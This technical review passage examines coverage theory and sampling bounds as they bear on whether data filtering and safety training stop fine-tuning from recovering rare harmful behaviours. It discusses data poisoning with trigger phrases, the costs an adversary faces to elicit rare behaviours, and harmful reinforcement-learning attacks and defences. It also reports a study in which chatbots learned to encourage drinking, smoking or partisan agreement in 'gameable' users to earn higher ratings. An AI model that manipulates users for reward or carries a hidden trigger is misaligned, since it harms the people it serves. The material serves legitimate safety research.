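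$$\mathrm{Cov}_{M_1}(\pi_T \,\|\, \hat\pi) \le M_2\cdot \mathrm{Cov}_{M_1/M_2}(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi)+\mathrm{Cov}_{M_2}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_D)$$

The factor M₂ appears because a response can be up to M₂ times as common in the task as in the corpus, so neglecting it can do up to M₂ times as much damage in the task.

Their example is a corpus that gives a correct response 10% of the time. The target gives only the correct responses, in the same proportions as the corpus, so each is ten times likelier than in the corpus. With M₂ = 10, the last term is zero because only ratios above M₂ count in the proof, and the error on the task is at most ten times the error on the corpus. For example, if 0.1% of the corpus's responses are at least 100 times rarer in the model than in the corpus, then at most 1% of the target's responses are at least 1,000 times rarer in the model than in the target.

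The same rule applies to a harmful target. If a tenth of the corpus's answers to some kind of question are harmful in the way an attacker wants, a model that covers the corpus well will cover the attacker's objective nearly as well.

### A behaviour in one response in a million

Suppose that one in a million responses in the corpus shows the behaviour and that the task requires it every time. The factor M₂ is then a million. The table compares three models that copy everything else in the corpus almost perfectly.

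| How often the model shows the behaviour | Share of corpus responses it makes at least 1,000 times too rare | KL divergence | Ratio of target to model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0 | 0 | 1 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 0.000013 | 1 trillion |
| Never | 1 in a million | infinite | infinite |

The model that never shows the behaviour has an error of one in a million on the corpus, which would ordinarily be an excellent result. Multiplying that by a million gives a bound of 1 on its task error, and an error of 1 means complete failure. The bound is exact here because Best-of-N gets no reward however many responses it draws.

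Developers might not notice the infinite divergence either, because they estimate the loss from a finite set of test documents, and the estimate looks normal if none of them contains the behaviour. A good average loss is therefore no evidence about whether a model has a rare dangerous behaviour. Even the model that copies the corpus perfectly would need on the order of a million draws to show the behaviour once, so reinforcement learning would need a lot of sampling to reach it.

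All this assumes that the behaviour is rare after every prompt. It could instead be rare because few prompts call for it. If one prompt in a million asks for a certain procedure and the corpus always provides it, a good model will readily give the procedure when asked. Whoever fine-tunes the model picks the prompts, so this kind of rarity offers little protection. Chen and colleagues assume that pretraining and later training share the same distribution of prompts, and note that dropping this assumption adds another coefficient for the mismatch.

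Models can learn some behaviours from very few examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), models learned from as few as 250 documents to produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. The number needed was nearly the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

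### When the training sample misses the behaviour

Chen and colleagues use a very simple model, with one prompt and two possible responses, to show how a learner can miss a behaviour entirely. The rare response has probability p, and training sets the model's probability to the response's frequency among the n examples. If it never appears, the model gives it probability zero. The chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). For p equal to one in a million:

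| Training examples | Chance that none shows the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% |
| 1 million | 37% |
| 3 million | 5% |
| 10 million | 0.005% |

When the sample misses the response, the divergence is infinite, but the coverage profile is only p. When n is well above 1/p, the model's probability is very likely at least half the true one. Chen and colleagues combine the two cases and find that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the profile is at most a constant times log(1/δ)/n. This bound can hold even when the model misses the response entirely, so it doesn't help someone whose task consists of that response.

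A behaviour that appears in one in a million documents will seldom be absent from a modern corpus by chance. A corpus of a billion documents would include about a thousand that show it. A filter that caught 99.9% of those would leave one on average, with a 37% chance of leaving none.

But a few leftover documents may not teach the model anything, because real models have limited capacity. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people into web text. When the biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a 70-million-parameter model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each about 3,000 times. A 410-million-parameter model trained on a larger set of biographies learned almost none of them when their share was 30% or less, but reached 80% accuracy at 40%.

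Gu and colleagues explain that a small model reduces its loss more by using its capacity on the web text than on the facts mixed into it. The share of the training data that must contain the facts for a model to learn them falls as models get larger, so a large model could learn from documents that slip past a filter even if they were harmless in a small test model. The result with the 250 poisoned documents probably differs because producing gibberish after a trigger takes very little capacity, while storing hundreds of thousands of unrelated facts takes a lot. Learning a dangerous procedure probably takes an amount somewhere in between.

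### The assumption that filtering tries to break

Chen and colleagues assume that the corpus covers the task, meaning that it includes high-reward responses with at least some fixed probability. Data filtering is meant to make this assumption false for harmful tasks. After filtering, π_D describes the filtered corpus, and the model may cover that corpus perfectly. But the ratio between the harmful target and the corpus becomes huge or infinite, so the rule for getting from corpus to task no longer guarantees anything.

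The rule gives an upper limit on the error, and a limit of 1 or more leaves every outcome possible, so it doesn't prove that the model will fail at the task. A model may still combine what it learned from other documents into a response that the corpus doesn't contain. The theory doesn't predict how often this happens, so finding out requires experiments that remove text from the corpus and then test the model.

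The coverage profile may also overstate the obstacle, because it compares the probabilities of whole responses. A model can give each of the many wordings of the same instructions a tiny probability and still produce the content fairly often. Chen and colleagues define a weaker profile that looks only at the final answer and ignores the reasoning before it. This profile is never higher than the full one and can be lower. Someone who only wants the dangerous information needs only the weaker coverage.

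### Estimating coverage without knowing the corpus distribution

Researchers usually can't measure the coverage profile directly because they don't know the probability that π_D assigns to a response. Distillation is an exception, because it trains one model to copy another whose probabilities are available. Malladi and colleagues instead use pass@K, the chance that at least one of K responses succeeds.

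This stand-in can be wrong in both directions. Qu warns that many draws can produce a correct answer by accident when there are few possible answers. If all K draws fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/K, at 95% confidence. The 10,000 failures that Clay and colleagues recorded for the film line therefore rule out only rates above about 3 in 10,000. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million draws without a success.

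Chen and colleagues propose another way to choose among several versions of a model. For each pair of versions, they count the held-out examples to which one gives at least N times the probability that the other gives. They then pick the version whose worst result against any other is the best. In the experiment with two opposite rules, this method selected a version that did better at Best-of-N than the version with the lowest divergence.

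A developer could use the same count to compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one on text about the removed subject, since both models' probabilities are available. The comparison would show how much less likely the filtering had made that text, but not how quickly fine-tuning could make it likely again.

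## The cost of reaching a rare behaviour by reinforcement learning

When fine-tuning uses only a reward, how quickly it can make a rare behaviour likely depends on how long the model takes to first produce that behaviour. Foster and colleagues proved lower bounds on this time. A learner may need few reward labels (scores for individual responses) however rare the behaviour is, but it has to sample more responses from the model when the behaviour is rarer.

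### Labels and samples

In their framework, a learner can draw a response to a prompt from a model, and can ask for the reward of a response. Foster and colleagues count these operations separately because a label may take a human expert or a long computer check, while a sample takes only computing time. The learner maximises

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

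Here r(x,y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, and rewards lie between 0 and R_max. The base model is π_ref. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the base model, and β sets its strength. The policy with the highest score is

$$\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response that the base model never gives stays at zero, whatever its reward. For this target, the coverage coefficient is

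$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

It never exceeds exp(R_max/β), because a strong penalty keeps the target close to the base model.

The learner chooses among models that multiply each base probability by an exponential of a weighted sum of d features of the response. This is roughly what happens when training changes only the last layer of a language model. Under this assumption, differences in reward are also weighted sums of the features, so a few labels can be enough. If d is 10, about ten accurate labels for sufficiently different responses determine the weights, and the learner can then predict the reward of responses it has never seen. XPO, an earlier algorithm designed to explore unfamiliar responses, gets within ε of the best score with on the order of d²/ε² labels, whatever the coverage. OnlineDPO, a more standard method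 that only samples from the current model and updates it, can need on the order of C_cov labels.

Predicting a response's reward doesn't produce the response, however. Foster and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm that is reasonably sparing with labels, the number of samples satisfies

$$T_{\mathrm{comp}} \gtrsim \min\left\{C_{\mathrm{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}$$

Since the coefficient never exceeds the second term, the limit is effectively C_cov.

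The proof hides one rewarded response among a large number of possible ones. All the others earn nothing and have features of zero, so seeing them gives no clue to the hidden one. A learner could ask for the rewards of responses at random, but this would take labels for about an eighth of all possible responses. It could guess the weights that make the hidden response likely, but almost every guess in a space of many dimensions points in a useless direction. Otherwise it has to sample from the base model until the response turns up. (The formal theorem has a third term, exp(β²d/2), for the guessing strategy, and for R_max = 1 it has exp(1/(2β)) in place of exp(1/β).)

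### A response that appears once in a million draws

Suppose that there is one prompt, that one response earns a reward of 1, and that all others earn 0. The base model gives the rewarded response with probability p. The optimal policy gives it with probability

$$\frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p + p\, e^{1/\beta}}$$

For p = 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.1, e^(1/β) is about 22,026, so this is 0.022026 divided by 1.022025, or about 2.2%. Dividing by p gives a coverage coefficient of 21,552. The other rows follow the same way.

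| Base model's probability | β | Optimal policy's probability | Coverage coefficient | e^(1/β) | Highest possible J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 2.2% | 21,552 | 22,026 | 0.002 |
| 1 in a million | 0.05 | 99.8% | 997,943 | 485 million | 0.31 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 99.6% | 99.6 | 22,026 | 0.54 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.05 | over 99.999% | 100 | 485 million | 0.77 |

The first row requires fewer draws than the second only because its target is less demanding. The rewarded response has a 2.1% chance of appearing at least once in 21,552 draws from the base model, about the same as its chance of appearing in a single draw from the optimal policy. The penalty is so strong here that the best possible score is 0.002. A learner could leave the model unchanged and be almost optimal, so the lower bound matters little in this case.

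Anyone who wants the response has to lower β. The coefficient then rises towards 1/p, which is its upper limit because no policy can give a response more than 100% of the time. With no penalty, the response therefore requires about a million draws in this example, compared with about a hundred for a response that starts at one in 100.

If a behaviour appears in one in a million responses, finding it once takes about a million samples. At 1,000 tokens per response and a dollar per million tokens, sampling costs $1,000, plus the cost of checking the responses. If the behaviour starts at one in a trillion, the same search costs a billion dollars. Making a behaviour a million times rarer therefore makes it much more expensive to reach for someone who has only a reward, but a rate of one in a million is not low enough to stop an adversary with a seven-figure budget.

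### What SpannerSampling achieves

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling. The number of samples it uses grows in proportion to C_cov, as in the lower bound, but the number of labels it uses doesn't depend on C_cov.

The algorithm first draws many pairs of responses from the base model and compares their features. It obtains rewards only for pairs that differ in a way the pairs already collected don't represent. These pairs form a small collection called the "spanner". The spanner's size has a fixed limit, however many pairs the algorithm draws, so the search for rare kinds of response uses samples rather than reward labels.

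The algorithm then estimates the reward from its labels. To choose new responses, it draws from the base model and accepts each response with a probability that rises with its estimated reward. If a response differs too much from anything in the spanner, the algorithm ignores the estimate, which would be unreliable. It obtains the rewards of the accepted responses, improves the estimate and repeats the process.

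The guarantee requires too many samples to be practical. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of samples is C_cov times R_max²/β² times the square of the number of labels. With a C_cov of a million, a β of 0.05 and only 100 labels, that is four trillion samples. The formula shows how this number grows as the behaviour becomes rarer, but in the one-response example plain repeated sampling would need far fewer samples.

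Using the final policy also takes a lot of computation, because each answer can require about C_cov draws from the base model. But a person who has found some successful responses can use them as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and so needs to do the search only once.

A better training objective can't replace this extra sampling in general. Foster and colleagues prove that, if a standard conjecture about hard computational problems is true, algorithms like XPO, which explore only by sampling from models in their own family, can't both run fast and use few labels.

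### Coverage token by token

In the earlier example of a twenty-step procedure, a policy that always succeeds has a coverage coefficient of about a million, but it only has to double the probability of the right choice at each step. Foster and colleagues define a token-level coefficient as the largest factor by which the policy raises the probability of any next token, given the text so far. In this example, that coefficient is 2.

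The amount of work the second algorithm, MTSS, requires depends on the token-level coefficient. MTSS works backwards from the end of the response, collecting informative partial responses it can restart from, so it doesn't have to produce the whole sequence by chance each time. The same method works when each action is a longer passage, such as one lemma in a proof.

This requires the further assumption that the optimal policy itself chooses each token according to a weighted sum of features. Foster and colleagues consider this assumption fairly minimal, but it means that the features of an unfinished response must indicate which continuations lead to reward. That seems plausible for a proof whose lemmas can be judged separately, and less so for a procedure that gives no information until it is complete. Foster and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept, with much worse dependence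 on the other quantities than SpannerSampling has.

When the token-level route is available, a one-in-a-million behaviour may take little training to reach if it is rare only because it requires many ordinary steps. The route does not reduce the training needed if the rarity comes from a single step that the model almost never takes, because the token-level coefficient is then large too.

### Training on a fixed set of preferences

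All of these algorithms can sample new responses. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used coverage to explain why this ability matters in preference training, where the data are pairs of responses labelled with the one a person preferred. Online methods fit a reward model to these pairs, then use it to score new responses from the model being trained. Offline methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) train on the pairs alone.

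Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage. Like the early condition on offline data, global coverage limits the ratio of a policy's probability of giving a response to the base model's, for every possible policy. One such policy always gives the base model's least likely response, so the limit must be at least the number of possible responses. Online methods need only local coverage, which limits the ratio for policies within a chosen KL divergence of the base model.

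If there are three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data compare only A with B, the DPO objective depends only on the ratio between the model's probabilities for A and B. Training could therefore move 90% of the probability to C without changing the objective's value, as long as that ratio stayed the same. An online method would soon sample C and could penalise the change. Song and colleagues show that a policy trained by DPO can end up infinitely far from the base model in KL divergence, even though DPO is derived from an objective that penalises this distance.

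Someone who fine-tunes offline towards a harmful objective therefore has less control over the result than someone who samples responses from the model and scores them. But offline training may also promote harmful responses that their data don't contain. Song and colleagues note that when a model generalises well across responses, offline training can raise the probability of good responses that are absent from the dataset.

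### What the lower bound leaves out

The largest omission is example answers supplied from outside, because the learner in the lower bound starts with no information about which response to look for. Someone who already has the hidden response can fine-tune on it without making the million draws, as in the film-line experiment.

Hints that fall short of a full answer can also be enough to help a model reach a rare behaviour. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes a result in which the number of queries needed to search a tree of choices grows exponentially with the tree's depth without hints, but only polynomially with them. It also cites work in which training on tasks of mixed difficulty lets a model progress from easier tasks to harder ones.

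The bound is also a worst case. Many real problems are easier because near misses earn partial credit or resemble the right answer. The proof uses a single fixed prompt, but a person can reword a request until the model gives the wanted response more often.

In other respects, the theory may make reinforcement learning look easier than it is. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* shows that coverage can deteriorate during training with policy gradients, the usual family of methods, even when the base model has good coverage. The small number of labels also depends on the theory's assumptions. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) studies a different family of models, for which the number of reward queries also depends on how likely the base model is to answer correctly.

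### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Experiments on mathematics and programming have tested how much a reward alone can improve a model. Most use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. The experiments compare average pass@k across many problems before and after training.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions of them trained with reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts. In another run, training raised the success rate on the training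 problems with one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model could solve. On the GSM8K benchmark, the base model solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but doesn't enable it to produce new ones. By contrast, a model trained on solutions from a stronger one beat its base model at every number of attempts per problem (k) they tested.

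Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued the opposite in *ProRL*. According to Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, *ProRL* found that longer, carefully controlled training can expand the set of problems a model can solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports evidence for both views. When training resumed from an apparent plateau for 2,000 more steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when the scoring ignored formatting. But in a separate test of 29 problems that a model had got wrong before training and right afterwards, the base model solved every problem within 64 attempts.

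*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the fall in pass@256. Training usually draws about eight responses per problem. If one of them is correct, the model's success rate is probably high enough that 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. More training on that problem can't improve its pass@256, but it concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often, which can make rare solutions to other problems disappear. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

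Although the average fell, the model learned during ordinary training to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times. But it lost the ability to solve a larger number. The researchers then designed BBG, a method that concentrates training on problems the model rarely or never solves in its eight attempts. The table gives pass@256 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Benchmark | Base model | Standard policy gradient | BBG |
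|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

BBG avoids the losses, but it adds much only on AIME 2025, which has just 30 problems, so the gain there is three problems.

In GRPO, a popular algorithm, a model can't learn from a problem on which all eight attempts fail. Cai and colleagues explain that GRPO compares each reward with the average for the same problem, so if every attempt scores zero, the differences are zero and the problem has no effect on the reward part of the update. Chen, Zheng and colleagues instead train on these failures with a reward of −1, which makes the model's usual mistakes less likely and everything else more likely. This helps only if the right answer has a usable share of the remaining probability.

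Practice on easier problems can also raise that share. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that long chains of reasoning fail mainly because small chances of error at each step compound, so improving the individual steps lets a model find solutions it couldn't reach before. In the twenty-step example, raising the success rate of each step from 50% to 90% raises the chance of a complete success from one in a million to about one in eight. Someone could do that by rewarding success on short tasks, without ever having seen the model complete the long one.

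*Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) trained models on physics problems in which a familiar formula stops being valid. Reinforcement learning rarely fixed the kinds of problem that the base model had never solved in 64 attempts, and neither a different reward nor more training changed this.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it will fail all 256 attempts in a test about three times out of four, and the problem will look unsolvable. So when a model solves an "unsolvable" problem after training, the training may have reinforced something the base model already did rarely, as the coverage theory would predict. Results from models of this size also don't show what much larger training runs can do.

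The effect of outside help is clearer. Cai and colleagues sampled each problem 256 times to find those at the edge of the model's ability. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these, then ran reinforcement learning on a wider set. They did this three times for each of five models. The table shows pass@256 on the AIME 2024 competition problems.

| Model | Base model | Reinforcement learning alone | With teacher's solutions |
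|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 26.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.7% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.3% | 36.7% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 16.7% | 13.3% | 20.0% |

Across three benchmarks, reinforcement learning alone lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points, while the version with a teacher raised it by 9.8. Results for reinforcement learning alone included large changes in both directions, including a clear gain for Qwen3-8B. That gain is evidence against a general rule that a reward alone can't expand what a model solves.

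The five base models had failed all 256 attempts in 538 cases. After training with the teacher's solutions, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that they had solved before. The base models would probably have solved some of the 226 in a second set of 256 attempts. The comparison also changes the choice of training problems along with the teacher's solutions, so the solutions may not explain the whole gain. Even so, each model received outside solutions to only about 60 problems, a tiny amount compared with a pretraining corpus.

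## Reinforcement learning on rewards that favour harm

The experiments on mathematics and programming rewarded correct answers, but a reward can also favour bad advice. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 language models in settings where some users reward harmful advice. They concluded that a model trained only on its own responses has a "safety buffer", because it rarely produces the responses that a harmful reward would reinforce. But studies of deliberate attacks have found that reinforcement learning damages safeguards more than supervised fine-tuning does. Coverage could explain much of this apparent conflict, though the experiments don't rule out other explanations.

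### Users who reward bad advice

Eshuijs and colleagues adapted three simulated environments from Williams and colleagues. In each, a chatbot answers a user's message, and a second language model predicts how the user would rate the answer from 1 to 10. This predicted rating is the reward. Half of the users are "gameable", meaning they prefer answers that please them now but harm them later. The other users' ratings roughly match their real interests.

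| Environment | Situation | What gameable users want | How the chatbot can recognise them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | A therapy chatbot's patient has an ongoing problem, such as heavy drinking | Encouragement to continue | Notes describe the patient as easily persuaded |
| Action Advice | A user asks a general chatbot about a first risky step, such as taking up smoking | Encouragement to try it | The message seeks validation |
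| Political QA | A user asks about a political topic | Agreement with their ideology | The message sounds entrenched |

In one Action Advice example, an aspiring fashion model asks about smoking to stay thin, and the chatbot calls the idea smart. When a cautious new parent asks about smoking to relieve stress, the same chatbot suggests relaxation techniques. But the reward doesn't require harm, because a gameable user may also highly rate a safe answer with a warm tone.

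The researchers trained the models with GRPO, drawing five responses to each prompt. GRPO's comparison of each reward with the group's average gives the response an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

R_i is the response's reward, and R̄ and σ_R are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. If four responses get a rating of 2 and the fifth gets 7, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, so the fifth has an advantage of 2 and the others have −0.5 each. A single unusual response can therefore have a large effect, but only if the model produces it. Each run used 600 prompts with five responses per prompt, for a total of 3,000 responses, half of them to gameable users.

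### Opposite effects of model size

The 11 models had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, and their developers had already trained them to follow instructions and avoid harm. To measure what they learned, another language model scored each response from 1 to 10 for how strongly it encouraged the harmful behaviour or, in Political QA, endorsed the user's politics. The harmful exploitation (HEX) gap at training step t is the average score for gameable users minus the average for the others:

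$$\mathrm{HEX}_{\mathrm{gap}}(t) = \mathrm{HEX}_{G}(t) - \mathrm{HEX}_{NG}(t)$$

The main results use the largest gap each model reached during training. The gap measures how selectively a model does harm, so a model that encouraged every user equally would have a gap of zero even if its encouragement harmed them all.

The table gives Spearman correlations, which range from −1 to 1 and show how closely two measures agree in ranking the models. Higher scores on the sycophancy benchmark, which tests whether a model adopts a user's stated opinion, indicate safer behaviour.

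| Environment | Gap and model size | Gap and general capability | Gap and sycophancy benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | −0.84 | −0.63 | +0.31 |
| Action Advice | +0.81 | +0.90 | −0.87 |
| Political QA | +0.72 | +0.76 | −0.57 |

Larger models exploited gameable users less in Therapy Talk but more in Action Advice and Political QA. The Political QA result is the least reliable, because leaving out a single model can reduce the correlation with size to 0.12. Most safety benchmarks didn't predict how much models exploited gameable users. The sycophancy benchmark clearly predicted it only in Action Advice, where less sycophantic models exploited them less. Better scores on a discrimination benchmark correlated with less exploitation in Therapy Talk (−0.64) but more in Political QA (+0.65).

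To find out why the effect of size reversed, Eshuijs and colleagues changed Action Advice in three steps to make it more like Therapy Talk. Presenting the chatbot as a therapist alone removed the positive correlation with size. Adding explicit notes about the user's vulnerability had a small and unreliable effect. When they also removed the differences in writing style, the correlations came close to those in Therapy Talk. The researchers suggest that larger models respond better to explicit reasons for caution but are better at detecting and exploiting a validation-seeking tone.

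A model's size alone doesn't determine its risk, because the prompt also affects how often it gives a harmful response. For example, a model that rarely encourages drinking when prompted to act as a therapist may do so more readily when prompted to act as a "helpful and friendly" chatbot.

### The evidence for a safety buffer

On-policy training uses responses that the model itself produces, while off-policy training uses responses from another source. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that on-policy training preserves a buffer that off-policy training bypasses. But they ran no off-policy or supervised training, so they have no numbers comparing the two. They instead compared models with and without safety training, all trained on-policy.

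Eshuijs and colleagues ran the Therapy Talk training on two base models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B. Both reached large HEX gaps, similar to those of the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no harmful exploitation. Size therefore can't explain why these chat models were protected. They attribute the protection to safety training, but chat models have also learned to hold a helpful conversation, which may make it easier for them to earn high ratings safely. The comparison also covers only two base models in one environment.

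The remaining argument for the buffer is about how GRPO learns. The earlier study used KTO, drawing one response to each of 160 prompts and training on the ten highest-rated and ten lowest-rated. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that a rare harmful response can enter training this way, whereas GRPO can reinforce only what a model produces consistently. The difference is probably smaller than they suggest. A behaviour that appears in 1 in 100 responses has an 80% chance of appearing among 160, whether the model answers 160 prompts once each or 32 prompts five times each. When it does appear, GRPO can give it the largest advantage in its group. Both methods also train on the model's own responses, so the use of on-policy data doesn't distinguish them.

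Two further results count against a simple version of the buffer. Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all began Therapy Talk with a gap of zero, but the 4-billion-parameter model's gap rose sharply in the second half of training and passed those of the two smallest models. In 100 samples drawn from each model before training, the initial gap also had no significant correlation with a model's size, capability or sycophancy score. The researchers conclude that initial responses don't reveal which models are susceptible.

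But 100 samples are too few to test this. A model that gives no harmful responses in 100 attempts could still have a true rate of about 3%, which would produce about 45 harmful responses to gameable users during training. The table shows the same calculation for other rates, assuming the rate stays constant.

| Rate of harmful responses | Expected number in 1,500 responses | Chance of at least one |
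|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.15 | 14% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0015 | 0.15% |

An initial gap of zero may also mean only that the model treats both kinds of user alike. For example, a model in Political QA could begin by agreeing with every user and then learn which users to agree with.

The second result comes from a finer measure, which compares how improbable each untrained model finds harmful and safe responses:

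$$\mathrm{RHS} = \log\frac{\overline{\mathrm{PPL}}(\text{harmful})}{\overline{\mathrm{PPL}}(\text{safe})}$$

PPL is perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probabilities to a text's tokens, and the bars indicate averages. Within each family, the more capable models usually assigned relatively lower probabilities to harmful responses, even in the environments where they later became more harmful. This counts somewhat against a coverage explanation but doesn't refute it, because the test responses came from a mixture of models, and a model can assign a low probability to each particular wording while often encouraging the user in some other wording.

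### Deliberately harmful reinforcement learning

In a harmful reinforcement learning attack, someone takes a model that refuses dangerous requests and trains it with a reward that is higher for harmful answers. As in any reinforcement learning, the attacker doesn't have to supply example answers. The attacker can use a downloaded model or a commercial service that trains a model on a customer's reward.

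*Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared this attack with supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers, using the same requests and similar amounts of computing. The table shows the share of HarmBench's 400 harmful requests that each model answered harmfully, and each model's accuracy on school mathematics problems. The supervised fine-tuning figures come from the most harmful of three runs.

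| Model | Harmful answers: before | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | Mathematics: before | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.8% | 39.8% | 45.8% | 81.0% | 40.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.8% | 44.0% | 45.0% | 89.4% | 49.4% | 89.2% |
| Ministral-8B | 21.5% | 43.8% | 56.5% | 73.0% | 43.2% | 75.0% |

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning sometimes produce similarly harmful models, but models trained with reinforcement learning retain much more of their ability. On malicious questions that require expert knowledge, accuracy rose from around 15% to between 50% and 65% after reinforcement learning, and to between 30% and 52% in the best supervised run for each model. The low starting scores probably reflect refusals as well as missing knowledge, so the increase doesn't mean that reinforcement learning taught the models the subject.

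Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always do this much damage. After a gentler run, Ministral-8B gave harmful answers 42.8% of the time and still scored 74.2% in mathematics. The supervised runs trained on a fixed set of answers, and better answers might have done less damage.

Research on harmless tasks suggests that the source of the responses matters more than the algorithm. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that on-policy reinforcement learning favours solutions close to the original model in KL divergence, while supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far away. Models that stayed closer lost less of their earlier abilities. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports only a moderate correlation, 0.52, between this distance and the loss of other abilities, but it also found that supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting when the examples came from a model trained by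 reinforcement learning. Staying close to the original model makes unfamiliar behaviour harder for an attacker to reach, but it also preserves the skills that make a harmful model useful to them.

In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) cite three studies, including the one by Feng and colleagues, as evidence that harmful reinforcement learning can compromise safety more severely than supervised fine-tuning. They also carried out the attack on a commercial training service, which they estimate can cost as little as $20. The average harm score of gpt-oss-20b on HarmBench rose from 0.25 to 79.2. Their proposed defence checks whether a customer's reward function prefers known harmful responses, and penalises the learning if it does. In tests, it reduced the harm score after an attack from 28.6 to 10 or less. The defence only works if a provider controls the training, so it can't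 protect a model whose weights the attacker has downloaded.

### Whether coverage reconciles the results

The rarity of harmful responses should protect a model only while they are too rare for training to sample and reward. They were far more common than that in the models that Feng and colleagues attacked, which already answered between 8% and 22% of HarmBench requests harmfully. If the rate were the same for every request, a policy that always answered harmfully would have a coverage coefficient of only about 5 to 13. At that level, the lower bound on sampling does not prevent training from finding harmful responses. Both sets of results would fit the theory if the larger chat models in Therapy Talk encouraged harmful behaviour less than once in several thousand responses.

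Before the attack, gpt-oss-20b had a HarmBench score close to zero, but it scored 5.34 on requests of the kind used in training, so the attack isn't a clear counterexample. These scores average a judge's ratings and aren't exact rates, but they suggest that the model produced harmful responses to some training requests, that these were rewarded, and that the change then spread to requests it had almost always refused. A low rate of harmful responses to the most dangerous requests may therefore offer little protection if the rate is higher on related ones.

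The defence that Feng and colleagues propose, TokenBuncher, is the closest thing to a direct test. It reduces the entropy of the model's responses to harmful requests, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If every response is nearly the same refusal, all of them earn nearly the same reward and there is little to reinforce. Feng and colleagues prove that

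$$\|\nabla J\| \le C\sqrt{\bar{H}}$$

where the left side is the size of the update that the reward calls for, H̄ is the average entropy and C is a constant. Because of the square root, entropy has to be very low to stop learning. For a choice between two tokens, moving from equal probabilities to 99.9% and 0.1% reduces the entropy by a factor of about 88 but the bound by a factor of only about 9.

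A first version of the defence reduced entropy on a fixed set of harmful requests. After an attack, 36.5% of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers on HarmBench were still harmful, as were 40.5% of the 7-billion-parameter model's, compared with about 45% for each without the defence. The low entropy did not carry over to all of the attacker's requests, and reinforcement learning amplified the harmful responses that remained. The full defence, which reduces entropy on responses the model generates during training, kept the share of harmful answers at 1.25% or less for all three models and four attack algorithms.

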